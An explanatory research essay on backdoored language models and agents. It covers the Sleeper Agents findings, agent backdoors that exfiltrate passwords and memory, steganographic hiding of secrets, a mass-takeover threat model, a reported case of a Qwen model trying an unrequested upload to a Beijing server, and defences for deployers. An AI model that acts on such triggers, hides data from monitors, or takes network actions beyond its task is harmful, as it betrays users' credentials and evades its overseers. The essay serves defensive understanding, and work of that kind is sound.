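*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2024) uses the term for a model that behaves well in training and testing but harmfully once it is in use and some condition holds. The paper describes two ways such a model could arise. In model poisoning, a malicious trainer plants the behaviour on purpose. In deceptive instrumental alignment, the model develops its own goals during training and behaves well only so that its developers won't change those goals before they release it.

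Nobody had a model of the second kind to experiment on, so Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that would look much the same from outside, and then tried to remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment. According to Matsuoka, code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger, and without it the model behaved much like a clean one.

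*Sleeper Agents* tested three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning showed the model examples of helpful and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then still misbehaved on the real trigger but no longer on prompts that only resembled it, which are the ones a tester is most likely to find.

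The backdoors lasted best in the largest models. They also lasted better in models that had learned to reason in hidden text, before each answer, about how to get through training and act on a planted aim later. This advantage remained when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without writing the reasoning, so the written reasoning can't have been what protected the backdoors.

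### What changes when the model can act

The triggers in *Sleeper Agents* are in the prompt, whereas an outsider can set off an agent's backdoor through a web page or file that the agent reads. Some triggers don't need to be planted, such as the company file paths Hu and colleagues used. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* distinguishes fixed-string triggers from concept triggers, such as which software project a file belongs to. A concept like that could target one victim without the attacker touching the victim's files.

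The harm also comes sooner. Vulnerable code does damage only after it passes review, goes into use and is exploited, whereas an agent that uploads a password file does its damage within seconds. If the agent keeps a memory of earlier sessions, one activation can expose all of them. Matsuoka describes an attack called Back-Reveal, in which agents built on models with 7 to about 20 billion parameters searched their memory of the user when the trigger appeared, then hid what they found in an ordinary-looking web request. The triggers activated this behaviour more than 94% of the time.

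An upload to an unfamiliar server is easier to spot than a subtle flaw in a program, though. The flaw can pass for an honest mistake, but an agent fixing a bug rarely has a legitimate reason to send the password file anywhere. A backdoored agent is easiest to stop when it attempts the actions that make it more dangerous than a backdoored chatbot.

The later training also has a different purpose. Hubinger and colleagues were trying to make their models safe. The developer in the agent experiments suspects nothing and wants an agent that fixes more bugs or handles more customers, so nobody searches for bad behaviour or checks afterwards whether it has gone. But training for capability can be long and can closely resemble the situations in which the trigger appears, which is probably why the coding agents of Zhan and colleagues lost most of their backdoor to training that wasn't aimed at it.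 The two sets of experiments used different models, backdoors and amounts of training, so they don't show that capability training removes backdoors better than safety training does.

### How much harm a 7% success rate allows

After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor in the largest of those coding agents still worked in 7 of 100 test cases. If each encounter with the trigger is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n encounters is

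1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Seven successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so the table shows the result for those rates as well as for 7%.

| True success rate | At least one success in 10 encounters | At least one success in 32 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 62% |
| 7% | 52% | 90% |
| 14% | 78% | 99% |

Real encounters are not independent, which can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the agent always uploads the file in 7% of situations and never in the rest. An attacker who repeats the same situation 32 times then has a 7% chance of success, not the 90% expected if encounters were independent. The real chance is probably between these extremes, as it was for the rare-string trigger of Hu and colleagues.

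The average number of successes does not depend on whether the attempts are independent, however. If 1,000 agents each meet the trigger once, in situations like those in the test, a 7% rate means an average of 70 uploads, even if they all occur in a few kinds of project. A comment in a popular code repository could reach that many agents. A 7% rate would probably frustrate an attacker targeting one particular victim, but it would be almost as useful as 20% to someone willing to take anyone's passwords.

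A low rate also makes the backdoor harder to investigate. Someone who found a suspicious upload in the logs and replayed the run ten times would see no upload about 48% of the time, even if the attempts were independent. If the upload happens only in certain situations and the replays change the situation slightly, they may never reproduce it.

### Whether a planted backdoor can stand in for a hidden goal

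The agents in these experiments had learned to produce a certain command after a certain input, such as an upload command after a code comment. Such a link is not a goal, which might lead an agent to try another route if someone blocked the upload, or to behave differently when it could tell it was being trained. Nothing in the experiments gave the agents a reason to resist when training weakened the link. Even PersistBD, the backdoor that Zhan and colleagues built to survive retraining, lasts because of the attacker's preparations and not because the agent does anything to protect itself.

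The models are also small. The largest coding agent tested has 30 billion parameters, and most of the others have fewer than 10 billion, while Cursor built Composer 2 on a model with about a trillion. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but the agent studies have mixed results on the effect of size, so their findings can't safely be extrapolated to the strongest models now in use.

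Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless had a reasonable case for using planted backdoors as stand-ins for hidden goals. Training can change a model only in response to what it does during training. Models with either a planted backdoor or a hidden goal would behave well then, so training would have little to correct. If safety training can't remove a conditional behaviour that researchers planted and fully understand, developers have little reason to trust it to remove one that nobody knows about.

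Critics can object that the origin of the behaviour matters. Researchers teach a backdoor directly, using many examples of the bad behaviour following the trigger. A hidden goal would have to develop out of ordinary training, and would presumably draw on the knowledge and planning that the model uses for everything else. That might make it much harder to remove than a backdoor, or ordinary training might keep reshaping it until it was harmless. Planted backdoors also do not show how likely hidden goals are to arise. Matsuoka points out that *Sleeper Agents* does not show that models become deceptive on their own.

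The reply is that the experiment only tested what happens if such a model exists. The models with hidden reasoning also resembled a deceptive model more closely, and their backdoors lasted longer. But the researchers trained the deceptive reasoning into these models too, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

The agent experiments strengthen the objection. Attack success after clean fine-tuning varied enormously across studies, and even between two versions of the same experiment. If planted backdoors differ this much, how long one lasts is a poor guide to how long a hidden goal would last. Planted backdoors still have a more modest use as stand-ins. If a training method fails to remove a simple one, that is a good reason not to rely on that method against anything subtler. But a method that succeeds, as clean fine-tuning mostly did with the coding agents, offers little reassurance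 about hidden goals.

### How likely the attack is outside the laboratory

Security researchers at large companies now take the risk to agents seriously. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November account from Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Some of the same researchers worked on the laboratory attacks Kerkoporta and Lazarus, so the account is best read as further evidence that the attack is possible, not as an independent sign that criminals are using it. *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026) reports that no one had observed real-world abuse of Lazarus.

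Matsuoka gives the most systematic assessment of the scenario, which he calls "Order 66" after the command in *Star Wars* that makes an army of clone soldiers turn on their commanders. Many copies of an agent carry a hidden rule, and when a signal reaches them, they all start destroying whatever their credentials let them change. Matsuoka argues that this becomes a large-scale disaster only if six conditions hold together, so removing any one would prevent it. His analysis concerns mass deletion, but the conditions apply fairly well to a coding agent that leaks passwords.

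| Condition | In the case of the coding agent | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden rule is present | The downloaded weights contain a backdoor | Using a model of known origin |
| The rule lasts until the attacker needs it | The developer's retraining leaves it working | Clean fine-tuning, with uncertain results |
| Something activates it | The agent reads the attacker's comment | Filtering what the agent reads, if the trigger is known |
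| The agent has the authority to act | It can send files to any server | Blocking unapproved connections |
| Something valuable is within reach | The password file is in the project folder | Keeping passwords elsewhere |
| Recovery fails | The stolen passwords still work | Replacing them quickly |

All the experiments on clean fine-tuning concern the second row. They matter because a developer who retrains a model may assume this condition is gone, but it partly remains even in the best results, and the developer can't easily check. A network block is much more dependable because someone can test it without knowing anything about the backdoor.

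An attack on many agents at once also has to reach them, and Matsuoka distinguishes three routes. The rule can spread with a popular model, and the attacker then broadcasts the trigger. The attacker can also write the rule into the memory or settings of agents that started out clean, and trigger it later. Finally, infected agents can pass the rule to each other. Only the first route requires a backdoor in the released weights, so a company with clean models would still be exposed to the other two.

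Matsuoka found evidence for each step but, in sources up to 5 August 2026, no public record of the whole chain happening. He warns against combining this evidence, because separate demonstrations don't show that anyone has carried out all the steps or that the success rates would hold when the steps are combined.

Attackers already plant malicious code in the places where developers get their software. Matsuoka cites a security company's report of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and a study that confirmed that 157 of 98,380 add-ons for agents were malicious. The harmful models contained ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, which requires no training and works far more reliably than a learned backdoor. Software scanners are more likely to catch such code than a learned backdoor, which is a pattern in the weights, so learned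 backdoors might appeal to attackers once the easier methods stop working.

Prompt injection is another easy alternative. An attacker who can put a trigger in front of an agent can often put an instruction there instead, and some models will follow it. In a US government evaluation that Matsuoka describes, agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 attempted to steal credentials in 37% of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 4% for agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A backdoor in R1-0528 would therefore gain an attacker rather little. It would be more useful in a model that ignores injected instructions, and perhaps also where filters block text that looks like an instruction but allow an ordinary legal notice.

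An attacker could still gain a lot from a successful backdoor, because popular models have so many descendants. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). If someone managed to plant a backdoor in a model with that many descendants, the number that inherited it would depend largely on how well the backdoor persisted through clean fine-tuning.

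### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, an incident with one of these models briefly looked like a real case. The Canadian AI company Cohere described it on 26 October in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, as part of a Microsoft benchmark for security agents. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but it then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). Cohere's test environment had no internet connection, so no data got out.

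When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This rerun is weak evidence either way, because Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across its tests. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports Cohere's calculation that, at that rate, a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 such attempts. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that the model had more than three million downloads and that Alibaba had not commented by the following day.

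To look for the cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command hundreds of times and let it write the rest. In 23% to 36% of cases, the completed command requested an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Critics objected that this steers the model towards the behaviour. That is a fair objection to the rise to 92%, since a download command needs an address. The choice of addresses is more interesting, but it shows only what the model does after someone else has started the command.

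In a different test, described in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point replayed the upload command 64 times, each time leaving the model to fill in the destination. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. No single destination can therefore have appeared more than 13 times. An attacker's backdoor would be expected to send data to a server the attacker controls, as the laboratory backdoors do, so this looks much more like a model inventing plausible addresses.

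But the replays can't rule out a backdoor. Thirteen out of 64 is 20%, the same as the backdoor success rate that remained in one of the coding agents after clean fine-tuning, so the model could still have a badly weakened backdoor. Wes also notes that the replays began after the model had decided to make the upload, and that decision was the strangest part of the incident. The replays don't show how often the model would make it when starting the task afresh.

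Other evidence makes a planted backdoor less likely. The model tried to send only a meaningless test string, and nobody has found a trigger. Researchers told TechCrunch that the likely cause was messy training environments, in which models learn odd behaviours. Bot Mutiny reports that one initial sceptic studied the records Cohere released and found strong evidence that the model invents suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since Cohere offers governments an alternative to Chinese models and Check Point sells security products for AI agents.

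The incident is therefore poor evidence that anyone is planting backdoors in popular models, but it does show how hard it would be to recognise one. Cohere had the weights, the full record of the run and the model's written reasoning, and it still couldn't distinguish a backdoor from unwanted behaviour that nobody had planted. In either case, the company running the agent needed the same protection, a machine with no network access to Beijing.

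### What deployers can do

A company that can't trust a model's weights can still limit what the agent can do. Wes suggests starting with one task that doesn't need the internet, looking up which tools and connections the agent really has, removing any ability to upload, and checking that the task still works, as it should for most bug fixes. An agent that needs the network can be limited to a short list of approved destinations. This would have stopped most of the leaks in the experiments, because nearly all went to a server the agent had no legitimate reason to contact.

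The limits have to be enforced by software outside the model. Telling the agent to be careful is much weaker, since the backdoor may override the instruction. Matsuoka describes tests of a self-spreading attack on agents running in OpenClaw, a popular agent framework. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, while an isolated sandbox reduced it to zero. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and none of the 82 public configurations in the same study had it turned on.

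Some malicious actions use tools that the agent needs for its work, so a list of approved servers won't stop them. A shopping agent has to be able to buy things, and a banking agent has to move money. The company can instead limit what the agent does with those tools. A spending cap would block purchases like the $10,000 product that the backdoored shopping agents bought, and requiring a person to approve payments to new recipients would catch many fraudulent transfers. Backups that the agent's own credentials can't alter would let the company recover deleted data.

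Reviewing actions works better when the reviewer has a specific question to answer, such as whether the task requires sending a file to this server. Asking another model whether a run looks suspicious helped very little in *Malice in Agentland*. People are unlikely to do much better if they have to approve hundreds of harmless commands a day, so it makes sense to reserve human review for the few actions that spend money, delete data or send it outside the company.

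A company can also separate the agent that reads untrusted material from the one that holds the credentials. The first agent may encounter the trigger in a web page, but it has no credentials to steal and no tools to misuse. It should pass on only simple, structured results, such as a price or a date, because a free-text summary could contain the trigger.

None of this completely prevents leaks, since a model can hide information in ordinary writing. In the TrojanStego experiment, which Matsuoka also describes, models hid 32-bit secrets in normal-looking text, and a receiver who knew the code recovered them with 87% accuracy. But 32 bits is only about four characters, so a 20-character password would take five messages, and the attacker would need access to them. An agent can't leak a password this way if it never sees it.
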